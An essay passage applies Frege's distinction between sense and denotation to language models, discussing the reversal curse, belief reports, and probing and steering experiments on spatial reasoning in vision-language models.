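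A perfect consistency score would be even less informative. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) proposes that a model understands what users want if, for any two prompts that an evaluator judges to have the same intent, the values the evaluator assigns to the model's responses have the same average and spread. A program that replied "Madrid" to everything would meet this condition. Consistency can show that a system ignores irrelevant differences between prompts, but a system with senses must also respond to the relevant ones.

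### Learning that A is B

Anyone who learns that the morning star is the evening star also learns that the evening star is the morning star. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models trained on an identity stated in one direction often fail to learn it in the other.

In "The Reversal Curse" (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and trained GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each. For one set of facts, the name always came before the description. Given the name, the model produced the right description half the time. Given the description, it never produced the right name, and the right name was no more probable than one picked at random. For another set, the description always came first. The model then supplied the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time,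 but almost never the description from the name.

GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is less direct, because nobody outside OpenAI knew which of these facts appeared in both orders in the training text.

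According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), "A is B" is only shorthand here. The fact about Tom Cruise and his mother relates two different people, and reversing it requires replacing "mother" with "son". "Venus is a planet" can't be reversed at all. But the invented descriptions were each supposed to fit exactly one person, so the sentences that used them did express identities.

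A difference in sense can't excuse the failure, because "A is B" and "B is A" express either the same thought or two thoughts so close that anyone who grasps both and accepts one will accept the other. But GPT-3's problem was mainly that it failed to retrieve the reversed sentence, not that it rejected it. Berglund and colleagues found that models can infer "B is A" when "A is B" appears in the prompt, so the failure concerns what they store during training. People have a milder form of the same problem. Someone who knows a poem by heart may struggle to say which line comes before a given one.

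Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) say in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the failure persists even after ordinary training on trillions of tokens, because a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. They propose training on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training only on forward facts leaves the weights needed for the reverse facts at zero.

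*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) again found that models trained to predict the next token scored close to zero when they had seen a fact only as "A is B" and were given B and asked for A. Models did better when training hid some words and made them restore the missing ones. On facts about invented celebrities, one such method reached 86.4 per cent and another 45 per cent. But the score fell back to zero if training never hid A, so that the model never had to produce it.

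Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for a single representation that the model could use for the fact in both directions, but didn't find one. The internal states for "A is B" and "B is A" remained far apart. With one training method, a simple classifier couldn't distinguish steps between a fact and its reverse from steps between unrelated facts. The models seem to have stored two entries, although the classifier could have missed a more complicated link between them. If Frege would count "A is B" and "B is A" as one thought, a thought can't be the same thing as an entry in a model's memory, but it might correspond to several entries that the model uses together.

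None of this makes much difference for Venus, because people have written many times both that the morning star is the evening star and that the evening star is the morning star.

### Two names in a belief report

Belief reports test Frege's distinction more directly. In the classic modern example, Lois Lane doesn't know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman, so she may believe that Superman is a hero without believing that Clark Kent is.

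*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) uses this example to prove that in English, either the denotations of expressions vary with context or the denotation of a sentence depends on more than the denotations of its parts. If neither were true, replacing "Superman" with "Clark Kent" could never change a sentence's truth value, but it can after "Lois Lane believes". Frege concluded that denotations vary with context. A learner therefore can't master English by finding one denotation for each word and using it everywhere, which is how the codes in Merrill and colleagues' arithmetic example worked.

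The same paper tested whether two models of the time, GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, registered the difference. It paired names with descriptions, such as "Yuri Gagarin" with "the first person in space", and kept only the pairs that the model could already connect. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" counted as equivalent. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" did not, because she might want to meet her neighbour Yuri without knowing that he had been to space.

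A classifier that received the models' vectors for the two sentences sorted such pairs perfectly, but it could have done this by detecting verbs like "wants" alone. The researchers therefore joined the two kinds of clause, so that every sentence contained both "speaks" and "wants to meet", and the answer depended on which clause contained the swap. Accuracy fell to 50.4 per cent for GPT-2-XL and 51.0 per cent for BERT-large, where guessing would give 50. With GPT-2-XL, the classifier labelled nearly every pair equivalent.

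This is good evidence that those models' sentence vectors didn't represent the distinction in a form the classifier could use. It is less clear that the models made mistakes that people wouldn't. The paper concedes that people without training would probably also call many of the "wants to meet" pairs equivalent. On one natural reading, a woman who wants to meet Gagarin does want to meet the first person in space, whatever she knows about him. The models are also tiny by current standards.

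Larger recent tests of belief reports vary whether the belief is true but keep the names the same. In *Belief in the Machine* (2024), when a belief was false, models correctly confirmed that someone held it about 80.7 per cent of the time if the believer was a third party called James or Mary, but only 54.4 per cent of the time if the believer was the user. Some responses addressed whether the claim was true instead of whether somebody believed it. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports a similar weakness in acknowledging users' false beliefs. The study it covers put 13,000 questions to 24 models, according to Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*.

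Frege would describe this as confusing a thought with its truth value. But developers train chatbots to correct users' mistakes, which could explain why the models do worse when the mistaken person is the user. A model that can report James's false belief presumably has the ability to report the user's.

*Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) observes that evaluations had not explicitly contrasted two ways of interpreting an expression. An intensional interpretation gives something like its sense, often as a translation into a formal language, and an extensional one gives what it denotes. For "the capital of Spain", the intensional task is to produce capital(Spain) and the extensional task is to answer "Madrid". The paper finds that models can work out what a phrase denotes from its parts, but that this is not what they do best.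 That is roughly what one would expect of a system with more sense than denotation, though a model can answer "Madrid" without its word being connected to the city.

A current chatbot can explain why Lois Lane's beliefs about Superman and Clark Kent differ, but philosophers have discussed the example so often that a good answer proves little. A fairer test would be to tell the model that two invented names belong to one person, then ask what follows about someone who has heard only one of them. McCarthy's puzzle about Mike's and Mary's telephone number, which Maida and Shapiro used for SNePS, already has this form.

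### How to read a vector and how to change it

Even if a model answered questions about invented names correctly, we wouldn't know what inside it produced the answers. Researchers use a few techniques to find out, and these are easiest to explain with a very small example.

Suppose a model represents each object in a picture by two numbers. The first is −2 for objects on the left and 2 for objects on the right, while the second depends on colour. A red circle on the left might be (−2, 5). A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to predict one property from these numbers. A probe for position would use the first number. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, and the probe usually learns a direction v such that the dot product h · v is high for one class of vectors h and low for the other.

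A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model might not use it. Steering tests this by changing the vector while the model is running:

h ← h + αv,

where α sets the strength. In the example, adding (4, 0) turns (−2, 5) into (2, 5). The circle's colour is unchanged, but its vector is now one for an object on the right. If the model then answers "right", it was using that direction. Researchers also try random directions of the same length, because any sufficiently large disturbance might change an answer.

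In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs, copy some internal vectors from the first run into the second, and check whether the second run's answer changes to match the first's. This can show which words and layers carry the relevant information.

### Circles, squares and swapped positions

Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, used all of these techniques on questions about where things are. In a typical scene, a red circle is to the left of a blue square, and the question is "Is the red circle to the left or right of the blue square?" They changed each case in two ways, both of which reverse the right answer:

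- **Location swap:** the circle and the square trade places, and the question stays the same.
- **Role reversal:** the scene stays the same, and the question becomes "Is the blue square to the left or right of the red circle?"

Each model had to answer both the original and the changed version correctly, which revealed failures that ordinary accuracy scores don't show. Two older language models scored 50 per cent on the drawn scenes by nearly always answering "left" or "above", but they got no pairs right.

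The researchers tested ten vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, and examined the internals of three: LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral, which have between 7 and 12 billion parameters. Each scene in the tests contained two or three coloured shapes on a grid. In the three conditions, the researchers gave the model a picture of the scene, gave the model a written description of it, or gave only that description to the model's backbone, the language model its developers had built it from.

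To isolate location, Song and colleagues took the model's vector for, say, "red circle" in the question and subtracted the average vector for all red circles. This removed the contribution of color and shape. They then averaged the results for all objects on the left to get a "location ID" for left, and did the same for the other positions. In scenes with three objects, the IDs for left, middle and right fell in that order along a line.

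Next they steered. They left the picture and the question alone, but pushed the circle's vector from "left" towards "right" and the square's the opposite way:

h(circle) ← h(circle) + α(ID(right) − ID(left))
h(square) ← h(square) + α(ID(left) − ID(right))

If the model uses these IDs, it should answer as though the shapes had traded places. The table gives the percentage of answers that flipped this way at the most effective layer.

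| Model | Picture | Description | Backbone with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 75.0 | 53.6 | 47.4 |
| InternVL3.5 | 93.8 | 87.0 | 65.1 |
| Pixtral | 87.5 | 82.3 | 46.4 |

Random directions, shuffled IDs and directions for the wrong axis had much weaker effects. This is strong evidence that the models' answers depend on something that stands for each object's location. Patching showed that, in a location swap, the useful information sits first in the vectors for the picture or description, then at the names of the objects in the question, and finally at the last token before the answer.

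Song and colleagues also found a direction for an object's role in the question. They compared the vector for the same object when it was the object to be located and when it was the landmark. The difference pointed roughly the same way for all objects. Weakening this direction made the models less likely to give the right answer. In all nine combinations of model and condition, strengthening it on a set of real photographs and their descriptions raised the share of role-reversed pairs that the models got right. For Pixtral with descriptions, the share rose from 57.8 to 65.7 per cent.

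These experiments covered only four relations (left, right, above and below), and the patching used only cases the models had answered correctly. The results show how the models succeed at an easy task, but they don't measure how well the models understand space.

### What training with pictures changed

The vision-language models usually did better than their own backbones on the same written descriptions. On the drawn scenes, Pixtral got both members of a role-reversed pair right 80.5 per cent of the time, compared with 51.2 per cent for its backbone. The version of InternVL3.5 in the table did so 89.8 per cent of the time, compared with 72.3 per cent for its backbone. But Qwen3-VL-8B did slightly worse than its backbone on the drawn scenes, and a larger InternVL3.5 did worse than its backbone on accuracy and location swaps with descriptions of photographs.

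In *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, a talk about this experiment, Paperno (2026) suggests that training with pictures sharpens a model's representations of objects and their roles, and that the improvement lasts when the pictures are gone. He calls this speculative. It fits Qin and colleagues' finding that image training helped models use the information they held about categories. But vision-language training also adds a great deal of text, including questions and answers about where things are. To separate the effects of pictures and text, someone would have to train a second copy of the backbone on the same text without the pictures.

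### A circle that doesn't move

Paperno also reads the experiment as a test of Frege's distinction. The location ID changes with the world but not with the question, so he takes it to represent a property of the *Bedeutung*, the object denoted. The role direction changes with the question but not with the world, so he takes it to be a component of the *Sinn*. Since researchers can find and steer the two separately, he concludes that the model contains the separation Frege required.

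The experiment separates information about the scene from information about the question, but it is harder to accept that this is the separation between denotation and sense. Steering the location ID changes the model's answer by changing its representation of the circle's position. The circle on the screen, which is what "the red circle" denotes, stays where it was and is not in the model. Paperno is careful to say "property of", but a representation of a property is still not the thing that has the property.

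A computer program generated the written descriptions from a fixed template, producing sentences like "there are a red circle, a blue square, and a green triangle." The backbone received only those words, so its location IDs would have been the same if nobody had ever drawn the scene. "The red circle" would then have denoted nothing, like "Odysseus", and the model would still have represented where the circle was supposed to be.

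A location ID might even be closer to a sense than to a denotation. "The evening star" presents Venus by when and where people see it, so a location can be part of a mode of presentation.

The role direction doesn't fit well as part of a name's sense, because "the red circle" has the same sense whether the circle is the object to be located or the landmark. The role changes the place of that sense in the larger thought. Switching the role also reverses the right answer, so it affects more than sense. Frege introduced senses to explain differences that remain when the denotations are all the same.

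Paperno's other evidence for senses has a similar difficulty. He mentions a feature that researchers found inside a model, which becomes active for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages. When they strengthened the feature, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. A sense is one particular way of presenting an object, so a feature that responds to the bridge however it is presented is a poor candidate for a sense and behaves more like a label for the bridge itself.

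Paperno proposes a further experiment in which the model has to choose a description for the same red circle each time. If the only other shapes were squares, "the circle" would be enough, but if there were also a blue circle, the model would need "the red circle". Researchers could then check whether the model's layers select the object first, the description first, or both together. This is closer to Frege's question because it involves two descriptions of one thing.

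It still wouldn't include a discovery like the astronomers'. For that, a model would have to be given information about one object under two names, without being told that both names refer to it. Researchers could give the object's location under the first name, check that the location was missing from the model's vector for the second, and then add a sentence stating that the two are the same object. If the location then appeared under both names while the vectors still differed in other ways, the model would have something that did at least part of what Frege introduced senses to do.
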